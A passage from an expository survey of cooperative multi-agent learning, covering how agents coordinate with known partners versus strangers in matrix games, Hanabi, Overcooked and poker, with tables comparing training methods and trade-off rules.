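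$$L = \underbrace{\tfrac14\cdot 1}_{\text{both safe}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\cdot 1}_{\text{one leads}} + \underbrace{\tfrac18\cdot 4}_{\text{clash}} + \tfrac38 L$$

The last term covers the three eighths of cases in which they must try again. Solving for $L$ gives 2, so the pair averages about 18 over ten rounds. The next table compares this "lead or follow" rule with simpler ones. A stubborn partner always plays action 1 or always plays action 2, with equal probability.

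| Agent's policy | With its own copy | With a stubborn partner | With a partner that plays safe, then copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always play 1 | 20 | 0 | 19 |
| Always play 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Play 3 first, then copy | 10 | 19 | 10 |
| Choose 1 or 2 at random until a match | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Lead or follow at random until settled | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The pure follower does best of these policies with stubborn partners, but as badly as the safe policy with partners that wait for a lead. An agent that is also ready to lead scores 1 point less with a stubborn partner and 8 more with the other two. It still loses 2 points in self-play because two identical agents need time to settle who leads.

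### A limit on learning with adaptive partners

The partners in that table react in simple ways. Loftin and Oliehoek show that no learning algorithm can succeed with every adaptive partner, even when partners forgive every early mistake.

Alice and Bob repeat a matrix game forever. Alice knows the rewards but not Bob's strategy $\phi$, and her score $V$ is her long-run average per round. Loftin and Oliehoek compare her strategy $\pi$ with the best of a set $E$ of simple alternatives, such as always playing the same action:

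$$\text{adaptive regret} = \max_{e\in E} V(e,\phi) - V(\pi,\phi)$$

Each alternative is judged by what Alice would have earned if she had used it from the start and Bob had responded to it. The theorem covers *open-ended* partners. If Bob is open-ended, the long-run average reward Alice gets from committing to an action for good doesn't depend on what happened before, so she can recover from any mistake.

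In the proof, both players have $N$ actions and earn 1 if they choose the same one and nothing otherwise. Bob starts by choosing at random, so Alice averages $1/N$. What he does next depends on her algorithm:

- **Alice eventually settles on one action.** Bob waits until she has almost certainly settled. From then on he matches one particular action whenever Alice has just played it, and chooses at random otherwise. He picks the action that she was least likely to settle on. She probably never returns to it and keeps averaging $1/N$, when committing to it would have earned 1.
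- **Alice never stops switching.** Bob predicts how long she will stay with her current action and starts matching it only after that. Any action would earn 1 if she kept to it, but she nearly always leaves too soon.

An algorithm might also decide at random whether to settle. By combining the two cases, Loftin and Oliehoek show that for any algorithm there is a Bob with whom Alice's regret is at least about

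$$\frac12\left(\frac{N-2}{N}\right)^2$$

With ten actions, that is a loss of 0.32 per round out of a possible 1.

The theorem is a worst-case result. Its proof tailors a different Bob to each algorithm, and these Bobs act at random for long stretches, which a partner who cared about the shared reward would have little reason to do. Some of them may be impossible for any computer to run, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable algorithm could succeed with every computable open-ended partner. The theorem also does not apply to an agent that knows its partner's strategy in advance, since the difficulty comes entirely from having to learn it.

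Guarantees are still possible if the partner responds only to a fixed number of recent actions, as in the three-step model of people carrying a table. Loftin and Oliehoek would prefer to assume that Bob adapts only for a good reason. He might choose the simplest of the strategies that are best given his beliefs about Alice. If he were sure that she would always play the first action, he would play it too, and would not need a plan to punish her. Alternatively, he might follow only a limited number of steps of "she thinks that I think". An agent that uses Bayes' theorem seems to need some such limit, because Alice's beliefs have to cover Bob's beliefs about her, which depend on hers. Loftin and Oliehoek have not yet turned either assumption into an algorithm with guarantees.

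### What experienced Hanabi players expect

People can avoid much of this difficulty by learning the same conventions before they play together. Players on hanab.live, an online Hanabi site, use the H-Group conventions, a published collection of techniques that they learn gradually and combine in different ways. Even players who have never met have learned from the same collection, unlike agents from separate training runs.

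The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* measures how well agents play with partners of this kind. Its human stand-ins learned to imitate players in over 100,000 two-player games from the site, then improved through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitated play. The table gives the agents' scores with these stand-ins in two-player games.

| Agent | Human games used | Mean | Median |
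| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of the stand-in | 101,096 | 22.76 | 23 |
| Trained with an imitation of people | 101,096 | 22.59 | 23 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Trained with an imitation of people | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |

The off-belief agent was trained without human games, yet its best-response gap is only about 1.7 points if a copy of the stand-in is close to the best teammate. The gap with Rank Bot was at least 8.35 points. Other-Play's median score is well above its mean, which suggests that it often played well but sometimes lost all three lives and scored zero.

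An agent's score also depends on how well its partner copes with surprising moves. In the off-belief study, the level 4 agent averaged only 16.76 with Clone Bot, a plain imitation of human play. In the newer challenge, plain imitation models scored zero in 11% to 18% of two-player games with copies of themselves, and further training reduced this to 0.1% or less. The improved models remember earlier moves, so they can respond when a partner does something unexpected.

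Telling an agent the conventions also helps. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, averaged 5.43 when its prompt described only the state of the game and 9.91 when the prompt also explained the conventions. Each figure comes from just 100 games, and newer models may do much better.

In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured how much people rely on meanings that hints don't literally have. For every card played, they calculated the probability that the play would fail, given only the literal content of hints and the visible cards. If eight equally likely possibilities remain for a card and three would fit on the stacks, that probability is 5/8. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that actually failed.

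The games between people and AI agents came from an older study that used three rule-based agents, called Outer, Intentional and Full. Outer gives informative hints without taking into account what the person will do next. Intentional chooses hints to prompt a particular action, and Full also checks the hints it receives for such prompts. For these games, the table counts only the people's plays.

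| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| Person with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| Person with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| Person with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |
| Two rule-based agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

People took about the same risks with all three agents, as if each hint had a purpose, but cards they played right after a hint failed 31% of the time with Outer and about 8% with the other two. Half the participants played two games or fewer, so many had little chance to learn that Outer was different. The researchers also found the difference between partners when they compared the same people's games with different agents.

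The mismatch was clearest when people played cards that no hint had touched. With human partners, these plays failed 22% of the time, compared with the 69% predicted from the literal meaning of the hints. With AI partners, they failed 84% of the time, more than the predicted 72%. People probably read meaning that wasn't there into the agents' hints about other cards, or into the lack of a hint. But failing less often than predicted doesn't by itself prove that two players share a convention, because it also happens when a partner tends to hint at playable cards.

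*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compares the same human games with off-belief agents. The gap grows from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, below the 26.2 of human pairs. In most situations, people resemble level 2 about as closely as level 5. The main exception is a hint that points to a card other than the ones it touches. When people played a card immediately after a colour hint about a different card, they beat the literal prediction by 61 percentage points, compared with 14 for level 5. After number hints, the figures were 41 and 10. These two kinds of play make up only about 4% of the cards people play, and Fukushima and Puphal don't estimate how many points an agent loses with people by misunderstanding them.

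A larger convention gap doesn't mean better play. Level 5 agents average 24.16 points when paired with their own copies, while the human games averaged 18.52. With more steps of reasoning, the agents played better with each other but did not learn the conventions that people teach one another.

Expert players seem to face the same choice between familiar partners and strangers. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, a 2022 study of Hanabi, two AI agents and a group of experts each played with a wide range of people. Both agents scored higher overall than the experts, who had all played for more than 500 hours. The experts did better than the agents when paired with other experts, although there were few such games. Many advanced players mostly play with people they know and refine their strategies together after each game, which may help explain both results.

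## How training can weigh known partners against strangers

Designers face the same choice between familiar partners and strangers when they decide what an agent's training should maximise. One way is to give the known partner $p_0$ a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and strangers the rest:

$$\max_{\pi}\; w\,J(\pi,p_0) + (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[J(\pi,p)\bigr]$$

Here $p$ is a stranger drawn at random. If designers want the highest average reward over all meetings, $w$ should equal the known partner's share of those meetings. A higher weight makes sense if mistakes with the known partner are more serious.

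Designers can also use one of three other rules, where $BR(p)$ is the best response to partner $p$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{worst case:}\quad & \max_{\pi}\,\min_{p}\, J(\pi,p)\\
\text{worst gap:}\quad & \min_{\pi}\,\max_{p}\,\bigl[J(BR(p),p)-J(\pi,p)\bigr]\\
\text{limited loss:}\quad & \max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[J(\pi,p)\bigr]\ \text{ if }\ J(BR(p_0),p_0)-J(\pi,p_0)\le\epsilon
\end{aligned}$$

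In the first two, $p$ can be any partner, including the known one. The third maximises reward with strangers while limiting the agent's loss with its known partner to at most $\epsilon$. As *ROTATE* points out, minimising the *average* gap is the same as maximising average reward, because the best response's score doesn't depend on the agent. Using the gap instead of reward therefore matters only when designers want to minimise the largest gap.

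### Where the rules disagree

Suppose that designers must choose between three policies. The last row gives the most that any teammate could earn with each partner.

| Policy | Known partner | Skilled stranger | Weak stranger | Average with strangers | Largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist | 20 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Adaptive | 17 | 16 | 3 | 9.5 | 4 |
| Safe | 10 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
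| Best response | 20 | 20 | 6 | | |

When the known partner has a weight of 80%, the specialist scores 16.8 and the adaptive policy scores 15.5. The adaptive policy is better when that weight is below about 65%. It also has the smallest worst gap, and it is the best choice under the limited-loss rule if designers accept a loss of 5 points with the known partner. If they accept a loss of only 2 points, they have to use the specialist.

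The worst-case rule leads to the safe policy, whose lowest score is 6. This policy scores 7 points lower than the adaptive policy with the known partner and 6 lower with the skilled stranger, but 3 higher with the weak one. No weight on the known partner relative to strangers would justify choosing it, because the adaptive policy earns more both with the known partner and with strangers on average.

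If we add a partner so uncooperative that no policy can earn anything with it, every policy has a worst case of zero, and the worst-case rule can't distinguish between them. The worst-gap rule still works because every policy has a gap of zero with that partner, so the other partners determine the worst gap.

A limit on the loss is easier to explain than a weight, and it allows compromises that a weight does not. In the single-round matrix game, each point gained with one kind of partner is lost with the other, so any weight other than one half leads to one of the two extremes, whereas a limit can produce a result between them.

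Training can limit how much reward an agent loses with a known partner by raising the weight on that partner when the loss exceeds the limit and lowering that weight when the loss is well below it. Rahman and colleagues used this technique to generate training partners that each call for a different response. They show that in two of their four test games, no fixed weight would have produced partners for all the responses an agent needs. Adjusting the weights during training produced partners for all of those responses in both games. Nobody seems to have used the technique to protect a cooperative agent's score with a known partner.

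### How much to practise with a copy

In most cooperative research, the known partner is a copy of the agent, and its weight is the share of practice games the agent plays with that copy. Fictitious Co-Play sets this share to zero. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried several values in *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination*. Their method, COLE, trains a sequence of Overcooked agents, and each new agent practises with its own copy and with earlier agents. The new agent generally practises more often with earlier agents that cooperate badly with the rest.

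Li and colleagues divided each batch of training games into four parts. A ratio of 1:3 means the agent played one part with a copy of itself and three with the earlier agents. They tried 0:4, 1:3, 2:2 and 3:1, but left out 4:0 because that is ordinary self-play. The next table shows how agents trained at 0:4 and 1:3 scored with unfamiliar experts, which were the best agents from four other training methods.

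| Kitchen | No self-play (0:4) | One quarter self-play (1:3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 169.76 | 212.80 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 182.80 | 178.80 |
| Coordination Ring | 118.08 | 166.32 |
| Forced Coordination | 46.40 | 86.40 |
| Counter Circuit | 90.72 | 105.84 |

Agents that practised with a copy of themselves for a quarter of the time scored 15 to 48 points higher with strangers in four kitchens than agents trained without this self-play. In the fifth kitchen they scored 4 points lower, which Li and colleagues consider within the margin of error. The agents without self-play also did much worse with their own copies. Adding self-play therefore generally helped with both kinds of partner, and this comparison shows little sign of a trade-off.

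Li and colleagues describe a game that suggests why. An agent trained without self-play and an expert both tried to use the same part of the kitchen, and they blocked each other for about 11 seconds of a one-minute round. They took another 7 seconds to resolve the conflict. A copy of itself is probably one of the most competent partners an agent meets in training, so without it the agent gets little practice at making room for an expert.

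The results were more mixed with the imitation of a human player, which is a weaker partner. The 1:3 agents scored highest in three kitchens and the 0:4 agents in the other two. Agents that spent at least half of their practice in self-play generally did worse, although all four ratios gave similar scores in Forced Coordination. Increasing self-play beyond about a quarter of practice therefore seems to reduce reward with this stranger.

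Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, also found that some self-play helps agents play with strangers in Hanabi. They compared six ways of training a main agent alongside a population of partners. Training both sides only to play well with each other did worst, and adding self-play for the main agent did best. Kang and colleagues' results in Counter Circuit suggest the same benefit from self-play.

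These studies don't settle how much an agent should practise with a known partner that isn't a copy of itself. A copy changes as the agent learns, so the two can adapt to each other, but a fixed partner keeps its own conventions. Practising more with a fixed partner may also prepare the agent less well for strangers than practising more with a copy would.

### Training for the worst case

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, train an agent with the least favourable mix of partners. Their method works as follows:

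1. Collect a fixed set of partners, along with a copy of the agent, and make all of them equally likely.
2. Estimate the agent's score with each partner.
3. Make the partners with low scores more likely and the others less likely.
4. Train the agent for a while with partners drawn from the current mix, and return to step 2.

Suppose the agent has two equally likely partners and scores 10 with one and 4 with the other. The program multiplies each score by a small step size, say 0.05, and subtracts the result from that partner's probability, which leaves 0 and 0.3. It then adds 0.35 to both so that they sum to 1, giving 35% for the easier partner and 65% for the harder one. To minimise the worst gap instead, the program raises the probability of partners with large gaps. This requires a best response to each partner.

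Villin and colleagues first tested the method in a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earn 4 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. The players have separate rewards, so the game is only partly cooperative. The agent trained with nine scripted partners, including one that always defects and another that copies the agent's last move.

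The second test was a cooking game similar to Overcooked, in which each cook sees only part of the kitchen. The ten partners differed in how much weight they gave to the team's reward and to avoiding penalties. The table shows results with the training partners. The cooking scores combine two kitchens.

| Training aim | Dilemma: average | Lowest | Largest gap | Cooking: average | Lowest | Largest gap |
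| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average reward | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 210 | 97 | 358 |
| Worst case | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 267 | 225 | 266 |
| Worst gap | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 232 | 144 | 231 |
| Self-play only | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 125 | 16 | 461 |

In the dilemma, training for the worst case raised the lowest score by 1 point but lowered the average by 10%. The training mix ended up containing only the partner that always defects, so the agent learned mostly to defect and never practised with cooperative partners.

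The worst-case agent lost the most reward with its most familiar partner, a copy of itself. Two copies earn 3 each, when they could have earned 12 by cooperating. Villin and colleagues think another policy could match the agent's worst case and do better overall. Such a policy could earn more with partners who cooperate at some point, but not with a copy of itself. To earn 3 with a partner that always defects, an agent must defect until it sees its partner cooperate, so two copies would always defect.

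Training for the worst gap led to a smaller loss in average reward, under 4%, and reduced the largest gap from 4.97 to 3.79. Neither method's loss clearly carried over to new partners. When Villin and colleagues tested the agents with 512 slightly altered versions of the scripted partners, the worst-case agent had the highest average, at 8.34, followed by the agent trained for average reward at 8.07 and the worst-gap agent at 7.96.

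In the cooking experiments, worst-case training produced both the highest average and the highest minimum reward with training partners. The agent trained for average reward was 57 points behind on average, and in one kitchen it still scored close to zero with at least one partner. It can't have finished learning, because a fully trained version would average at least as much with its training partners as any other agent. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing mix of partners in worst-case training worked like a curriculum and sped up learning. That is a good reason to use the method when training time is limited (here 40 million steps), but these results don't show how much average reward a fully trained agent would lose by training for the worst case. With unfamiliar partners, the averages were 196 for the worst-case agent, 172 for the worst-gap agent and 151 for the agent trained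 for average reward.

The method also comes with a guarantee for strangers who resemble the training partners, but it is weak. The worst case can fall by up to

$$\tfrac12\,\epsilon\,T^2\,r_{\max}$$

where $\epsilon$ here measures how far strangers differ from the training partners, $T$ is the number of rounds and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in a round. In the dilemma test, with $\epsilon = 0.5$, this comes to 11.25 points. The agent's worst score was only 3, so the guarantee says nothing useful, and it gets weaker as games get longer.

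### Keeping difficult partners cooperative

Training can search for partners the agent finds difficult instead of using a fixed set, but the search may produce partners that sabotage the game. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, describe partners that learn a secret handshake, then play well with anyone who completes it and sabotage the game with everyone else. Their method, GOAT, searches only among partners that a generative model can simulate. The model learned from cooperative games and doesn't change during the search, so it shouldn't produce saboteurs.

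GOAT searches for partners that score much higher with copies of themselves than with the agent. This difference in score approximates the best-response gap, since a partner's copy isn't always its best teammate.

*ROTATE* instead rewards the search for finding partners that someone can play well with. It adds $\lambda$ times the best response's score to the gap, which guarantees that the best response earns at least

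$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}\,R_{\max} + \frac{1}{\lambda+1}\,R_{\min}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the score of the best possible team and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest score the agent could get with any partner. If these are 200 and 0, setting $\lambda$ to 1 guarantees 100 points and setting it to 3 guarantees 150. A partner could still behave well with its best response and sabotage the agent in situations that the best response never reaches. *ROTATE* therefore measures the gap from every situation that comes up in training, as well as from the start of the game.

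It isn't clear that gaps are a better target than rewards in practice. Chaudhary and colleagues report that using the gap was critical to the success of GOAT, which got the best results with human partners among the methods they tested. But *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) found that two gap-based curricula did worse in Overcooked than random selection, while a reward-based one did better. Rewards also did better than gaps in Villin and colleagues' cooking experiment. They suspect that their best responses, trained for only 10 million steps, were too rough. If a best response scores 50 points too low, the gap is 50 points too small, and training may neglect a partner with whom the agent has a lot to learn.

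### A trade-off curve from poker

Poker players face a competitive version of this choice. A player with a model of an opponent can exploit that opponent's weaknesses, but may then lose heavily to someone who plays differently. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced *restricted Nash responses* to control this risk. The method solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability $p$ and can otherwise play whatever hurts the agent most. The agent learns an equilibrium strategy, which is safe against everyone, when $p$ is 0, and the best response to the model when $p$ is 1.

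Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy wins more against the model than theirs without a larger worst-case loss, because such a strategy would also have done better in the modified game. The same reasoning applies to the weighted objective for cooperative agents. At any weight strictly between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more with the known partner than the best policy for that weight without earning less with strangers. Training with a range of weights therefore finds a series of best compromises, and a designer with a limit in mind can pick from them.

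The next table shows winnings in two-player Texas Hold'em, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. The first number in each cell is the winnings against the opponent the strategy was meant to exploit, and the second is the average against all eight opponents in the test. For the restricted responses, Johanson and colleagues chose $p$ to give a worst-case loss of about 100 in a simplified version of the game.

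| Target opponent | Best response | Restricted response | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S1399 | 118 / −11 | 112 / 58 | 68 / 56 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 / −129 | 85 / 43 | 36 / 56 |
| A80 | 1,048 / −148 | 293 / 46 | 41 / 56 |

The restricted response won only 5% less than the best response against S1399 and did far better against the other opponents. It won 72% less against A80, a very weak program. Because the loss depends heavily on the opponent, a single point on the trade-off curve between winnings and worst-case loss can be misleading. Johanson and colleagues traced the whole curve for two opponents by varying $p$ from 0 to 1. Both curves bend sharply, so a player can avoid most of the worst-case loss by giving up a small part of the winnings.

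Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, found a similar bend in a small poker game called Leduc hold'em. Against one opponent, a weight of 0.5 achieved 46% of the possible gain with only 6% of the best response's worst-case loss. The curve varied a lot between opponents, so their agent tries several weights during play and uses a strategy only after calculating that its worst-case loss is within a set limit. Choosing at random between the best response and the equilibrium strategy did much worse, with a worst-case loss almost 14 times the limit. In a cooperative game, switching at random between a specialist and a safe policy would likewise only average their scores, and a policy trained for the weighted objective might do better.

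The worst-case measure transfers less well to cooperative games. A poker player can fall back on an equilibrium strategy whatever the opponent does, but no cooperative strategy guarantees a good score with a partner who refuses to help. A curve for cooperative agents should therefore use their average score with strangers, or their worst score with competent strangers.

No study of cooperative agents appears to have traced a full curve of this kind. COLE comes closest by testing four ratios, but Li and colleagues report scores with expert partners for only two of them, and the known partner is always a copy of the agent. Forkel and colleagues varied the entropy bonus, which changes how robust an agent is but doesn't set a weight for any partner.

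### What a study would need to report

Researchers could trace the curve in Hanabi by taking Rank Bot as the known partner and agents with other conventions as the strangers. They could then train agents with weights of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% on Rank Bot. To make the trade-off visible, they would need to report:

- The score with the known partner and the score with strangers at every weight, for agents with the same network, the same memory and the same amount of training. They should also show that scores had stopped improving, since unfinished training can hide a loss, as it did in the cooking experiment.
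- The score of a best response trained for each partner, with at least as much practice as the agents under test.
- Separate scores for each partner, with the spread across training runs. Readers could then apply any of the four rules to the same results.
- Whether the agent knows which partner it has, since there may be no trade-off if it does.

Testing five weights with five runs each would require training 25 agents. Training one agent with COLE takes one to two days per kitchen on a machine with two graphics processors, so a similar study in Overcooked would take 25 to 50 machine-days per kitchen, plus the time to train the best responses. If the curve bends as sharply as the ones in poker, designers can gain a lot of reward with strangers while losing little with the known partner. If it is closer to a straight line, they will have to decide how much each partner matters.
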